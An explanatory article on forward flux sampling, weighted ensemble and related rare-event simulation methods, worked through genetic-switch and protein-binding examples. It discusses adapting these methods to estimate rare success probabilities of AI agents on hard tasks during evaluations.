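# Forward flux sampling, weighted ensemble and transition path sampling, and their use for estimating rare success by AI agents

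## Rare transitions, rates and the measurement of progress

Forward flux sampling, weighted ensemble and transition path sampling are methods for simulating events so rare that an ordinary simulation almost never produces one. Physicists and chemists developed them to study processes such as chemical reactions, protein folding, crystal formation in liquids and the flipping of genetic switches. Such a system stays near one state for a long time, then moves to another when many small random fluctuations happen to push it the same way. Forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble estimate how often this transition happens by combining shorter stretches of simulation, while transition path sampling collects complete examples of the transition. Researchers have since begun to apply the same ideas to language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time, and to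 AI agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it run code and use other tools over many steps.

A protein might change shape about once a millisecond. A molecular dynamics simulation, which computes the motion of every atom, advances in steps of about a femtosecond, so simulating one change takes about a trillion steps on average. van Erp (2010), in *Dynamical Rare event simulation techniques for equilibrium and non-equilibrium systems*, wrote that such simulations could cover nanoseconds to microseconds. The change itself usually takes much less than a millisecond, so nearly all the computing goes to simulating the wait before it.

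Suppose an AI agent completes a long task, such as breaking into a well-defended test network, once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries the task a few hundred times will almost certainly see no successes. The success rate may still matter, because over a million attempts the agent would succeed about ten times. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that rare outputs of language models are worth studying because behaviour that never appears during development is likely to appear once enough people use the model.

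### The error of direct sampling

Direct sampling means running the system from the start N times and counting successes. Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the true probability of success. The average score is p. The average of the squared score is also p, since 1 and 0 are their own squares, so the variance of a single score is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add, which gives the observed fraction of successes a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Its standard deviation, divided by p, is the relative error:

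relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN))

When p is small, this is very close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of successes. The values for p = 0.00001 are given below.

| Attempts (N) | Expected successes | Relative error | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 10% | practically none |

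If an agent's chance of success is one in 100,000, then 10,000 attempts will most likely produce no successes, and an evaluator cannot tell from that result whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Even one success would raise the estimate to one in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Estimating the chance to within 10% takes ten million attempts.

Splitting the event into stages can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its probability, p. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) studied a relative of forward flux sampling that replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next level from the current one. For a relative error ε, direct sampling needs (1 − p)/(pε²) runs, while the staged method needs about ((ln p)² − ln p)/ε² draws, not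 counting the work of sorting them. At p = 0.00001 and an error of 10%, that is roughly 14,400 draws instead of ten million.

The comparison makes the staged method look better than it is, because it assumes that at every level the user can draw fresh, independent samples from the runs that get at least that far. Bréhier and colleagues call this assumption a severe limitation in practice. It holds when a single number describes the whole system, since the user can restart from that number. Describing a protein or an agent takes far more than one number, and the user must then choose a quantity to measure how far a run has got.

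### States, rates and waiting times

Any such calculation needs a starting region, state A, and a target region, state B. For the protein, A could be every arrangement of its atoms that counts as the old shape. The rate constant, k, is the expected number of transitions from A to B per unit of time spent in A.

A single number, the rate constant k, can describe the timing only if the system's chance of leaving A in the next instant does not depend on how long it has been there. The waiting time T then follows an exponential distribution with density k·exp(−kT) and mean 1/k. In *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*, Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009) give this as the normal case, provided that the crossing is quick compared with 1/k. For the protein above, k is 1,000 per second, so a one-microsecond simulation has about one chance in 1,000 of catching a transition. When waiting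 times are not exponential, the rate constant no longer has a clear meaning. Van Erp lists several common definitions, including the transition probability per unit time and the inverse of the average stay in A, which agree only in the exponential case.

### Detailed balance and the Boltzmann distribution

These systems are stochastic, meaning that chance affects their motion, so two runs from the same starting point diverge. Staged methods depend on this because restarting a deterministic system from a stored point would only repeat the same path.

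Some stochastic systems also obey detailed balance: in the stationary state, each step occurs exactly as often as its reverse. If π(x) is the long-run probability of configuration x and P(x→y) the probability of stepping from x to y, the condition is

π(x)·P(x→y) = π(y)·P(y→x) for every pair x and y.

Suppose a system has three states in a ring and steps clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each state. But between any two neighbours, the clockwise step happens nine times as often as the anticlockwise one, so detailed balance fails and a film of the system would look different played backwards. If the two directions were equally likely, the system would still spend a third of its time in each state, but detailed balance would hold. The share of time spent in each state therefore doesn't determine which way the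 system tends to move.

Allen and colleagues call a system "equilibrium" if its rules of motion obey detailed balance, whether or not it has reached its stationary state. The long-run probabilities of such a system are known in advance because they follow the Boltzmann distribution, in which a configuration with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/θ), where θ is the thermal energy and is proportional to temperature. Nonequilibrium systems, such as a living cell that keeps making and destroying proteins or a liquid under constant shear, lack detailed balance. Their stationary distribution is not known in advance, and their motion is not reversible in time.

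The older techniques for rare events, known as Bennett–Chandler methods, rely heavily on the Boltzmann distribution. The user places a dividing surface between A and B and splits the rate into two factors. One is the probability of finding the system on the surface rather than in A, and the other is the speed at which it crosses from there, corrected for trajectories that cross and turn back. Only the probability is tiny, and the Boltzmann distribution lets the user compute it without waiting for the system to reach the surface. If the surface is 20θ higher in free energy than A, the factor exp(−20) is about two in a billion. Short simulations that begin on the surface give the speed.

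This shortcut fails without detailed balance, because no energy function then gives the probability of being on the surface. The user would have to measure that probability by running the system and waiting, which is the original problem. Standard transition path sampling has a similar difficulty, because the weight it assigns to a path includes the stationary probability of the path's first point. Forward flux sampling was developed to address this, and it only runs the system forward.

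### Progress, the committor and a Z-shaped route

Staged methods need a progress coordinate, a quantity that increases on the way from A to B. Sometimes the choice is easy. Allen and colleagues note that for a crystal forming in a liquid, researchers usually count the particles that have become crystalline. For a polymer passing through a pore, they can count the units that have gone through.

Such a quantity should track the committor, the probability that a trajectory started from a given configuration reaches B before it returns to A. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) traces its use as the standard of progress to work by Du and colleagues and by David Chandler's group in the late 1990s. The committor is 0 in A and 1 in B. Configurations with a committor of 0.5, which are equally likely to reach A or B first, make up the transition state. To measure the committor,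 a researcher starts many runs from one configuration and counts the fraction that reach B first. A hundred runs are enough to measure a committor of 0.5 to within about 0.05, but near A, where the value may be 0.00001, the measurement again requires the ten million runs given in the table.

A reaction coordinate describes true progress. Ideally it is the committor itself or a simple function that tracks it. *Optimal reaction coordinates and kinetic rates from the projected dynamics* (2023) reports that the field widely regards the committor as the optimal choice. However, *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) disputes that the committor is the exact reaction coordinate, and Allen and colleagues point out that it depends on every coordinate of the system and so explains little about the mechanism. This last objection matters less to someone who only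 wants a probability, because the committor is a probability of success.

The path ensemble is the set of successful trajectories from A to B, each with its probability under the system's dynamics. It describes how the transition happens, for example which part of a protein folds first.

A coordinate that looks reasonable can mislead, as the following example shows. The system moves on a square map with sides of length 1, where height represents energy, x runs from left to right and y from top to bottom. State A is the top left corner and state B is the bottom right. A single narrow valley joins them in the shape of a Z, running right along the top edge, diagonally down to the bottom left corner, and right again along the bottom edge. The valley has steep walls and a level floor, so the system is equally likely to move either way along it. For such a random walk, the committor equals the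 fraction of the valley's length between A and the system. The valley is 1 + 1.41 + 1 = 3.41 long.

The coordinate x is a poor measure of progress. The value x = 0.5 occurs at three places on the route, with committors of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85. A run that first reaches x = 1 has the same x as B, but it is in the top right corner, where its chance of success is only 0.29. The coordinate y is better, but still not good. It never decreases along the route, but it stays at 0 along the whole top edge and at 1 along the whole bottom edge, which together make up 59% of the distance. A system that has only just left A therefore has the same y as one in the top right corner.

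Allen and colleagues use a Z-shaped landscape to make this point. They add that no linear combination of x and y describes the route, because the route turns twice while the lines of equal value of any such combination all run in one direction. They suggest placing a string of reference configurations along the valley and measuring progress by the nearest one. This works well once someone knows roughly where the valley runs.

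Researchers can't inspect a map of a system with thousands of dimensions, but they can still use the committor to test a coordinate. They collect configurations that share one value of the coordinate and measure the committor of each. According to *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020), a good coordinate gives a single sharp peak in the distribution of committor values, while a wide spread or several peaks indicate a poor one. The Z-shaped valley would give three peaks at x = 0.5.

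### From molecules to agents

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) suggests adapting weighted ensemble to estimate how often AI agents solve hard tasks. This requires finding a counterpart in the agent's work for each of the method's physical terms.

| Molecular simulation | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The agent's record so far, together with the state of its environment |
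| Trajectory | A run |
| State A | The start of the task |
| State B | The completed task |
| Return to A | The end of the run without success |
| Committor | The probability that a run continued from this point completes the task |

The analogy is weakest in the row on failure. A molecule that fails to cross falls back into A and makes repeated attempts, so a rate per unit of time makes sense for it. An agent that fails has submitted a wrong answer or used up its budget, and the next attempt starts from a clean copy. The natural quantity is therefore p, the probability that one attempt succeeds, which is the committor at the start of the task.

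The row on configurations is sound but hard to put into practice. Dorman and colleagues explain that a language model assigns a probability to each next token given all the tokens before it, and that the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, stresses that each token depends on the entire past, and that the stored form of that past grows with every token. To restart an agent halfway, an evaluator must restore all of the text the model can still see, as well as the files, running programs and anything else the agent has altered, because restoring the text alone would start a different run.

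An agent's run does not satisfy detailed balance. Each step adds to the record and uses part of the budget, and no later step undoes this, so steps that can occur have zero probability of being reversed. Even an agent that deletes a file it has just written does not return to its earlier state.

The agent also cannot be run backwards. That would require the probability of each token given the tokens that follow it, which a model that writes from left to right does not supply (Taguchi, 2026, *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*). Giving the model the text in reverse order only scores a different text in the usual direction. Sagawa constructed a backward process in this way to measure irreversibility, and found with the small model GPT-2 that reversing the text token by token mostly measured the broken grammar. This process cannot be used to recover how an agent reached a given state.

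Detailed balance does appear in some experiments with much simpler agents. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on), asked for another such word, and counted the transitions between words. With GPT-5 Nano, which produced 645 different words, transitions around loops of three words were about as probable in one direction as in the other, as detailed balance requires. For an agent that proposed formulas to fit a set of data, the measured ratios of forward to reverse steps correlated at 0.92 with the ratios expected under detailed balance. For control agents whose states were random strings of digits, the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.43.

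In these experiments, a state is one short output with no history attached, so the agent can return to it. Song and colleagues warn that the description may lose its meaning when states involve many tool calls and exchanges with an outside environment, and long tasks consist mostly of these. For long tasks, an evaluator therefore has to rely on methods that only run the system forward. Agents have one advantage over nonequilibrium systems in physics. Every attempt starts from the same prompt and prepared environment, so the evaluator already knows the distribution of starting points, which a physicist would have to find by simulation.

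## Forward flux sampling: the flipping of a genetic switch

Forward flux sampling simulates a rare transition through a series of short runs, each starting from a point that an earlier run reached on the way to the transition. Allen, Warren and ten Wolde (2005) introduced it in *Sampling rare switching events in biochemical networks* to study genetic switches, which are small networks of genes with two stable patterns of activity. Bacteriophage lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, has such a switch. The virus can lie dormant in its host's DNA or multiply and kill the host, and it leaves the dormant state spontaneously only about once in ten million bacterial generations. A direct simulation would have to run for a very long time to show one flip. The switch also lacks detailed balance, which rules out methods that start from a known stationary distribution.

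### Two genes that repress each other

Allen and colleagues simulated a much simpler switch. A piece of DNA carries a gene for protein A, a gene for protein B and a control site. Two copies of the same protein can join into a pair, which can attach to the control site. While a pair is attached, the DNA doesn't make the other protein. A cell with many copies of A therefore makes very little B, which is called state A, and a cell with many copies of B makes very little A, which is called state B.

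An active gene makes proteins at an average rate k, and the unit of time is 1/k. Pairs of proteins form and split with rate constant 5k. They attach to the DNA with rate constant 5k and detach with rate constant k, and single proteins decay with rate constant 0.25k. The simulation uses the Gillespie algorithm, which keeps a count of every kind of molecule. At each step it uses one random number to choose the time until the next reaction and another to choose the reaction, then updates the counts.

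The model has two versions. In the general switch, a pair of A proteins and a pair of B proteins can sit on the control site together, and the DNA then makes neither protein. In the exclusive switch, the site holds only one pair at a time. In both versions, the progress coordinate λ is the number of B proteins minus the number of A proteins, including those in pairs. State A covers values of about −25 and below, and state B covers values of about 25 and above.

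With these rate constants, both switches flip often enough that direct sampling can measure the flipping rate, which gave a check on the new method. The last column of the table converts the results into average waiting times for a gene that makes one protein per second.

| Switch | Flipping rate, direct sampling | Flipping rate, forward flux sampling | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | (4.21 ± 0.05) × 10⁻⁵ k | (4.11 ± 0.07) × 10⁻⁵ k | 6.6 hours |
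| Exclusive | (9.4 ± 0.2) × 10⁻⁷ k | (9.5 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁷ k | 12 days |
| Exclusive, with slower protein decay (0.175k) | not measured | (1.92 ± 0.09) × 10⁻⁹ k | 16.5 years |

Forward flux sampling and direct sampling agree wherever both are available. Direct sampling of the exclusive switch took nine billion time units and produced 8,808 flips. Forward flux sampling reached similar accuracy 40 to 90 times faster, depending on where the boundaries of A and B lay. For the general switch, it was only three to six times faster. Forward flux sampling took about the same computing time for both switches, although the exclusive switch flips 45 times less often.

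No direct measurement confirmed the rate in the last row. Measuring it directly with an error of 5% would require observing 400 flips, which at that rate would take about 210 billion time units, 23 times as long as the longest direct run in the study.

The difference between the two switches comes from the control site. Suppose the cell is rich in A and a rare fluctuation produces a pair of B. In the general switch, this pair can attach at once, next to the pair of A already there, and stop the production of A. The existing A proteins then decay, and the cell passes through a stage with few proteins of either kind before B takes over. In the exclusive switch, the B pair can't attach until a second fluctuation detaches the pair of A, and the B pair may break up or decay before that happens.

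The recorded flips also showed the effect of the lack of detailed balance. The switch and its stationary distribution are symmetric between A and B, but the paths from A to B passed through different configurations than the paths from B to A. A method that drew its starting points from the stationary distribution would therefore have started from the wrong mixture of configurations.

### The direct algorithm

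In *Simulating rare events in equilibrium or non-equilibrium stochastic systems* (2006), Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde simplified the procedure into the method now called direct forward flux sampling. The user first chooses a series of interfaces, λ₀ < λ₁ < … < λₙ, where λ₀ lies at or just outside the edge of A and λₙ is the edge of B.

1. Run the system in state A. Each time it leaves A and reaches λ₀, count one crossing and store the complete configuration. Further crossings do not count until the system has been back in A. If it happens to enter B, put it back in A and let it settle. Stop after N₀ crossings. The initial flux, Φ, is N₀ divided by the length of the run, leaving out any time spent in B.
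2. Pick one of the stored configurations at random and run the system from there until it either reaches λ₁ or returns to A. Do this M₀ times, and store the end point of every run that reaches λ₁. The fraction that succeed is the estimate of p₀, the probability of getting from λ₀ to λ₁ before returning to A.
3. Launch M₁ trial runs from randomly chosen end points at λ₁, and continue each one until it reaches λ₂ or returns to A. This gives p₁ and a set of end points at λ₂.
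4. Continue in the same way until trial runs reach B, then multiply Φ by all the probabilities.

A trial run from λ₃ counts as a failure only when it enters A, so one that falls back below λ₂ may still recover.

For the exclusive switch, Allen and colleagues used 1,000 stored crossings and seven stages:

| Stage (values of λ) | Trial runs | Fraction that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| −24 to −22 | 6,000 | 0.25 |
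| −22 to −18 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| −18 to −15 | 4,000 | 0.30 |
| −15 to −12 | 4,000 | 0.26 |
| −12 to −9 | 5,000 | 0.24 |
| −9 to −4 | 5,000 | 0.24 |
| −4 to 24 | 4,000 | 0.34 |

The seven fractions multiply to about 0.000076. The initial flux was 0.0122k, so the rate is about 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ k, which agrees with direct sampling. Every stage had a success probability of at least 0.2, although only one in 13,000 crossings of the first interface led to a flip. Averaged over many such calculations, the method matched the accuracy of direct sampling with about a thirteenth of the simulation steps. The 2005 study reported a larger saving for the same switch. The interfaces and numbers of trials used here were not tuned.

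Forward flux sampling is more efficient than direct sampling because it makes use of failed attempts. In direct sampling, a run that reaches λ = −9 and falls back adds nothing to the count of flips. Forward flux sampling stores the configuration at −9 and starts several new runs from it.

The system must cross the interfaces in order, without skipping any. This is easy to guarantee for the switch, because each reaction changes λ by at most one. Hussain and Haji-Akbari (2020), in *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling*, warn that many commonly used coordinates do not meet this condition. They also explain that the user can place each interface after the previous stage has finished, and can stop the calculation once nearly every trial run succeeds, because the system is then past the barrier and on its way to B.

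### Deriving the rate

The rate formula follows from counting events in an imaginary direct simulation, long enough to contain many transitions. Let T be the total time during which the system was more recently in A than in B. During that time the system leaves A and reaches λ₀ on n₀ occasions. On n₁ of these it goes on to reach λ₁ before returning to A, on n₂ it reaches λ₂, and so on, until on n_B occasions it reaches B. The rate constant is the number of transitions divided by the time, and the same number can be written as a chain of ratios:

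k_AB = n_B/T = (n₀/T) × (n₁/n₀) × (n₂/n₁) × … × (n_B/nₙ₋₁)

The intermediate counts cancel. The first ratio is the initial flux Φ, and each later one is the fraction of arrivals at an interface that get to the next. This gives

k_AB = Φ × p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ₋₁

The cancellation works only if every attempt that reaches an interface has already crossed all the earlier ones.

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent, so the chance of reaching λ₂ may depend on how the system got to λ₁. Each ratio is an average over the attempts that actually reached the interface from A, so it includes the effect of their histories on the configurations in which they arrive.

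Two configurations of the switch can have the same λ but different chances of flipping, because different proteins can occupy the control site. Suppose 1,000 attempts reach λ₀. Half have a favourable control site and a 0.4 chance of success at each of the next two stages, and the other half have a 0.1 chance at each. At the first stage, 200 favourable and 50 unfavourable attempts succeed, so p₀ is 0.25, and 80% of the attempts that reach λ₁ have a favourable site. At the second stage, 80 favourable and 5 unfavourable attempts succeed, so p₁ is 85/250, or 0.34. The product of p₀ and p₁ is 0.085, which is correct because 85 of the original 1,000 attempts passed both stages.

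A user who assumed that the system had no memory of its past, and started the second stage from an even mixture, would have found 0.25 again and a product of 0.0625. Forward flux sampling avoids this error because it starts trial runs from the stored end points of earlier successes, which already contain the right mixture. Milestoning, a related method described in the 2009 review by Allen and colleagues, does assume that the system loses its memory between interfaces.

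The argument requires the user to store everything that affects what happens next. For the switch, this means the count of every kind of molecule and what is bound to the control site, not just the value of λ.

### Recovering whole paths

The same calculation also yields complete transition paths from A to B. For each successful trial run, the user records its configurations and the stored point from which it started. The user can then trace a run that reached B back to its starting point at the last interface, then back through the trial run that produced that point, and so on to A. Together, these runs form a continuous trajectory that obeys the system's own dynamics throughout. Allen and colleagues proved that the paths appear with the correct weights, so they form a sample of the path ensemble.

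However, the paths are not all independent, because several successful runs can start from the same stored point. The paths form a tree with few branches near A and many near B. If each stage has 1,000 trial runs and a success probability of 0.1, about 100 points are stored at each interface. Each point leads to an average of one success at the next interface, but by chance about 37% lead to none. Four stages after λ₁, only about 31 of the 100 points stored there still have descendants among the roughly 100 paths that reach B. The sample therefore contains less information about the early part of the transition than about the end.

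Allen and colleagues compare this loss of ancestors to genetic drift. The loss becomes serious when the number of stored points is close to the number of interfaces, because all the final paths may then descend from one or two crossings of λ₀. Their tests used 500 to 1,000 initial crossings per calculation.

### Branched growth and the Rosenbluth-like method

Direct forward flux sampling completes one stage for all the paths before it begins the next. Two variants build paths one at a time.

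Branched growth launches k₀ trial runs from a single crossing of λ₀. Each success becomes the starting point for k₁ new trial runs, and so on. Dividing the number of branches that reach B by the product of all the k values gives an estimate of the probability of reaching B. The user averages this estimate over many starting points, including those from which no branch reached B.

For the exclusive switch, the numbers of trials per point were 6, 5, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4. Their product is 48,000, and with the success fractions in the table, an average of between three and four branches reach B from each starting point. Doubling the number of trials at all seven stages would multiply that average by 128, and the late stages would take far more computation. With too few trials, most trees die out early, so branched growth is efficient only within a narrow range of trial numbers. Branched growth resembles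 RESTART, an older method that engineers developed to estimate rare failures in telecommunications networks.

The Rosenbluth-like method, named after a technique for simulating polymer chains, also launches several trial runs at each interface, but continues from only one success, chosen at random. Its paths don't branch, which makes them easier to analyse, and it requires little storage. But continuing from only one success under-represents paths that would have produced many branches in a branching method. To correct for this, the method weights each path by the product of the numbers of successes at each interface, so a path with a product of 18 counts nine times as much as one with a product of 2.

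All the variants gave flipping rates between 9.3 and 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ k for the exclusive switch, and the amount of computation they needed differed by at most a factor of about four. *Forward flux sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events* (Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde, 2006) recommends the direct version when the aim is only to find a rate, because its efficiency depends least on the user's choices.

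### The statistical error

Suppose that all M_i trial runs from interface i have the same probability p_i of success. The estimate of p_i then has a relative variance of (1 − p_i)/(p_i M_i), by the same reasoning as for direct sampling. When independent estimates with small errors multiply, their relative variances add. This gives the approximate formula derived by Allen and colleagues:

relative variance of the rate ≈ Σ (1 − p_i)/(p_i M_i)

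The sum runs over the stages, and its square root is the relative error. The formula leaves out the error in the initial flux, but a run in A can usually measure that flux accurately with little computation. The formula also requires enough trial runs for at least one to succeed at every stage.

A transition with five stages, each with a success probability of 0.1, has an overall probability of 0.00001, the value used earlier to show the limits of direct sampling. With 1,000 trial runs per stage, each stage adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. The total is 0.045, so the relative error is √0.045, or about 21%. Direct sampling has the same error when (1 − p)/(pN) = 0.045, which takes about 2.2 million full runs. Forward flux sampling uses 5,000 trial runs, each covering only part of the transition, although those that fail at a late stage still have to return to A.

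An error of 10% would require 4,500 trial runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, which is not far above the 14,400 draws in the idealized case that Bréhier and colleagues analysed.

Once there are enough stages, adding more makes little difference. The next table applies the formula to the same overall probability, with 5,000 trial runs divided equally among the stages.

| Stages | Success probability per stage | Trial runs per stage | Relative error |
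|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 5,000 | 447% |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 21% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 714 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 500 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 250 | 25% |

Even one intermediate interface, placed so that both stages are equally hard, reduces the error by a factor of nine. The slight rise in error at 20 stages overstates the harm of dividing the route too finely, because trial runs between closely spaced interfaces are shorter.

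### Unequal starting points and correlated stages

The formula rests on two assumptions that real systems often violate. One is that every stored point at an interface has the same prospects. When they differ, each stage contributes an additional term, which is approximately

U_i/(p_i² N_i)

where N_i is the number of stored points and U_i is the variance of the success probability among them. Suppose that, in the five-stage example, half the points at each interface after the start are dead ends and the other half have a success probability of 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but U is now 0.01. With 100 stored points, each of the four later stages contributes an extra 0.01, which is more than the original 0.009. The total error rises from 21% to 29%. Launching more trial runs from the same 100 points would reduce only the original term. Reducing the new one takes more points.

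The other assumption is that the results at different interfaces are uncorrelated, meaning an unusually good set of points at one interface has no effect on success at the next. In practice, a favourable feature can persist through several stages, as the control site did in the example with 1,000 attempts. The estimated rate is still correct on average, but the formula does not include the effect of early luck on every later stage.

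Allen and colleagues tested their predictions on a single particle moving in two dimensions under random forces, in a force field without detailed balance. The predicted errors and costs closely matched the measured ones. The agreement was much poorer for the genetic switch, where both the cost and the variance could differ from the predictions by a factor of about 10. In their 2009 review, they report differences of up to a factor of 10 in the efficiency, defined as one divided by the product of cost and relative variance, and note that successive interfaces are more likely to be correlated in the switch.

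If the variance is wrong by a factor of ten, the error bar is wrong by a factor of about 3.2. The formula gives a relative error of 6.6% for the seven-stage calculation on the exclusive switch and 21% for the five-stage example. If the true variances were ten times larger, these errors would be 21% and 67%. The formula is therefore useful for planning a calculation, but a safer way to obtain an error bar is to repeat the whole calculation several times and measure the scatter. The 2005 study averaged its results over ten independent calculations. *Practical guide to replica exchange transition interface sampling and forward flux sampling* (Hall, Leines and colleagues, 2022) also treats convergence checks as crucial to a reliable result.

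### Conditions for using the method

Forward flux sampling, like any staged method, requires that trial runs from the same stored point can turn out differently. The Gillespie algorithm guarantees this because it draws new random numbers at every step, but ordinary molecular dynamics is deterministic. Every stored point in such a simulation would have a success probability of either 0 or 1 in the error formula, so the error would depend mainly on the number of points, no matter how many trial runs started from each.

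Researchers have solved this by coupling the simulated molecules to a weak source of random noise. Allen and colleagues argue in their 2009 review that this probably disturbs the dynamics very little, because molecular trajectories that start almost identically diverge within a few picoseconds anyway. The noise also has to take effect quickly, because if two runs from the same point stay nearly identical until they reach the next interface, the second adds almost no information.

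The progress coordinate does not have to be the true reaction coordinate. The difference between the numbers of B and A proteins is not the true one, because the state of the control site also affects the chance of a flip. In principle the choice of coordinate affects only efficiency, but a poor one can lead to wrong results when few paths are sampled. *Non-equilibrium pathways between cluster morphologies in active phase separation* (2025), which used the roundness of a cluster of particles as its coordinate, notes that a good choice can determine whether a calculation is feasible.

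Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, point out that methods of this kind must also start again for each new question, meaning a new starting distribution or time limit. Their alternative is to simulate runs that begin in B and relax into A, then train a neural network on the reversed runs as examples of successful transitions. The trained network guides simulations from any starting point in A, without a progress coordinate. In a model of a small peptide, this took less computation per question than adaptive multilevel splitting when the starting region was narrow. But a reversed run is a valid transition only if the system obeys detailed balance, so this approach would not work for the genetic switch.

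## Weighted ensemble: a peptide binding to a protein

Weighted ensemble, like forward flux sampling, makes extra copies of simulations that have advanced towards a rare event. It runs the simulations in parallel and makes the copies at regular time intervals. Each simulation, or walker, has a weight, which is its share of the total probability, and copies divide the original's weight between them. Zwier, Pratt and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Atomistic Simulation of Pathways and Calculation of Rate Constants*, used the method to simulate a peptide from the protein p53 binding to the protein MDM2. The peptide is a short chain of amino acids with no fixed shape before it binds. p53 suppresses tumours, and MDM2 disables it by binding to it.

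The simulation followed the molecules in atomic detail and produced 182 independent binding pathways, each a continuous trajectory from separate molecules to a bound pair. This took 15 days on 3,500 processor cores. The calculated binding rate agreed well with the measured rate.

A progress coordinate for binding has to reflect orientation as well as distance, because two molecules can touch without fitting together. In a similar simulation of two other proteins, barnase and barstar, Saglam and Chong measured both the smallest distance between the proteins and how far two of barstar's amino acids were from their positions in the known structure of the bound pair. *The RED scheme* (DeGrave, Bogetti and Chong, 2020) reports that this simulation kept 1,600 walkers going for 650 intervals of 20 picoseconds, so no trajectory was longer than 13 nanoseconds. The whole calculation used less than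 1% of the simulation time another group had spent on the same process with a different method.

### Splitting and merging walkers

*Weighted-Ensemble Brownian Dynamics Simulations for Protein Association Reactions* (Huber and Kim, 1996) introduced the method with a much cruder model of binding. It represented the proteins as two hard spheres, each with four contact points. A reaction required three of the four points to come within 2 ångströms of their partners at once. If the spheres touch in random orientations, the chance of this is about two in ten million.

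The algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide the range of the progress coordinate into bins and choose a target number of walkers per bin. Start a set of walkers whose weights add up to 1.
2. Run every walker for a fixed time τ under the system's ordinary dynamics.
3. Sort the walkers into bins.
4. Where a bin has too few walkers, split some of them. Splitting replaces a walker of weight w with m identical copies of weight w/m. Where a bin has too many, merge some. Merging replaces two walkers of weights a and b with one of weight a + b, which continues from the first walker's configuration with probability a/(a + b) and otherwise from the second's.
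5. Go back to step 2, recording the weight that arrives in B during each interval.

Suppose there are four walkers, each with a weight of 1/4. After one interval, three are in the first bin and one has reached the second, and the user wants two in each. The walker in the second bin splits into two copies of weight 0.125. The first bin has a total weight of 0.75, so each of its two walkers should have 0.375. The user can achieve this by dropping one of the three at random and sharing out its weight. There are still four walkers with a total weight of 1, but half of them are now in the second bin. (Merging two of the three by the rule in step 4 would leave weights of 0.5 and 0.25, which is also correct.)

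Repeating this step keeps some walkers at the top of the barrier at all times, though their weights may be extremely small. The user then measures many arrivals of tiny weight in B, instead of waiting for one arrival of full weight as in direct sampling. For the two spheres, Huber and Kim estimated that their method was about 1,600 times as efficient as the standard technique of the time. For a particle climbing a one-dimensional barrier of similar height, the factor was 14,000.

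### Why the average is right for any choice of bins

Suppose the three walkers in the first bin have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 of reaching B, and the walker in the second bin has a probability of 0.3. Without resampling, the expected weight that reaches B is a quarter of the sum of these four probabilities, or 0.0975.

With resampling, each walker in the first bin survives with probability 2/3 and then has a weight of 0.375. Its expected weight is 2/3 × 0.375 = 0.25, the same as before. The two copies in the second bin have a combined weight of 0.25, also unchanged. Merging preserves expected weight too, because a walker of weight a that merges with one of weight b survives with probability a/(a + b) and then has weight a + b, so its expected weight is a. The expected weight that reaches B is therefore still 0.0975, wherever the user draws the boundary between the bins.

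Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008) extended this argument to systems with memory, whose next step depends on their entire past, in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*. They treat each walker as a whole trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting point multiplied by the probability of each later step, given everything before it. A copy inherits the full history of the original, so its next step has the right probabilities. If the weighted walkers correctly represent the distribution of trajectories at the moment of resampling, they continue to do so afterwards. The bins only guide the choice of which trajectories to copy or drop, so the user may change them during the simulation.

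Zhang and colleagues tested this on a random walk over a square grid in which the walker prefers the neighbouring sites it has visited least often. They measured the share of walks that reached a wall 15 steps to the right before reaching a wall one step to the left. Weighted ensemble gave 10.865% with an uncertainty of 0.015, and direct sampling gave 10.854% with an uncertainty of 0.004. In another test, they chose a random number of bins between 50 and 100 before every resampling, and the results still matched those from fixed bins.

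### Why the variance depends on the bins

The same four walkers show how much the choice of bins can affect the error. The table assumes that, after a single resampling, each walker runs until it reaches B or fails.

| Resampling | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0975 | 0.136 |
| Walker with a 0.3 chance in its own bin | 0.0975 | 0.121 |
| Walker with a 0.01 chance in its own bin | 0.0975 | 0.171 |

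In the second row, the most promising walker splits in two, and the error falls. In the third row, the user has chosen a misleading coordinate that puts the least promising walker in a bin of its own. That walker splits, while the most promising one shares a bin with two others and has a one-in-three chance of being dropped. The average is still correct, but the error is larger than with no resampling. Zhang and colleagues likewise found in practice that weighted ensemble could be more or less efficient than direct sampling, depending on the random walk.

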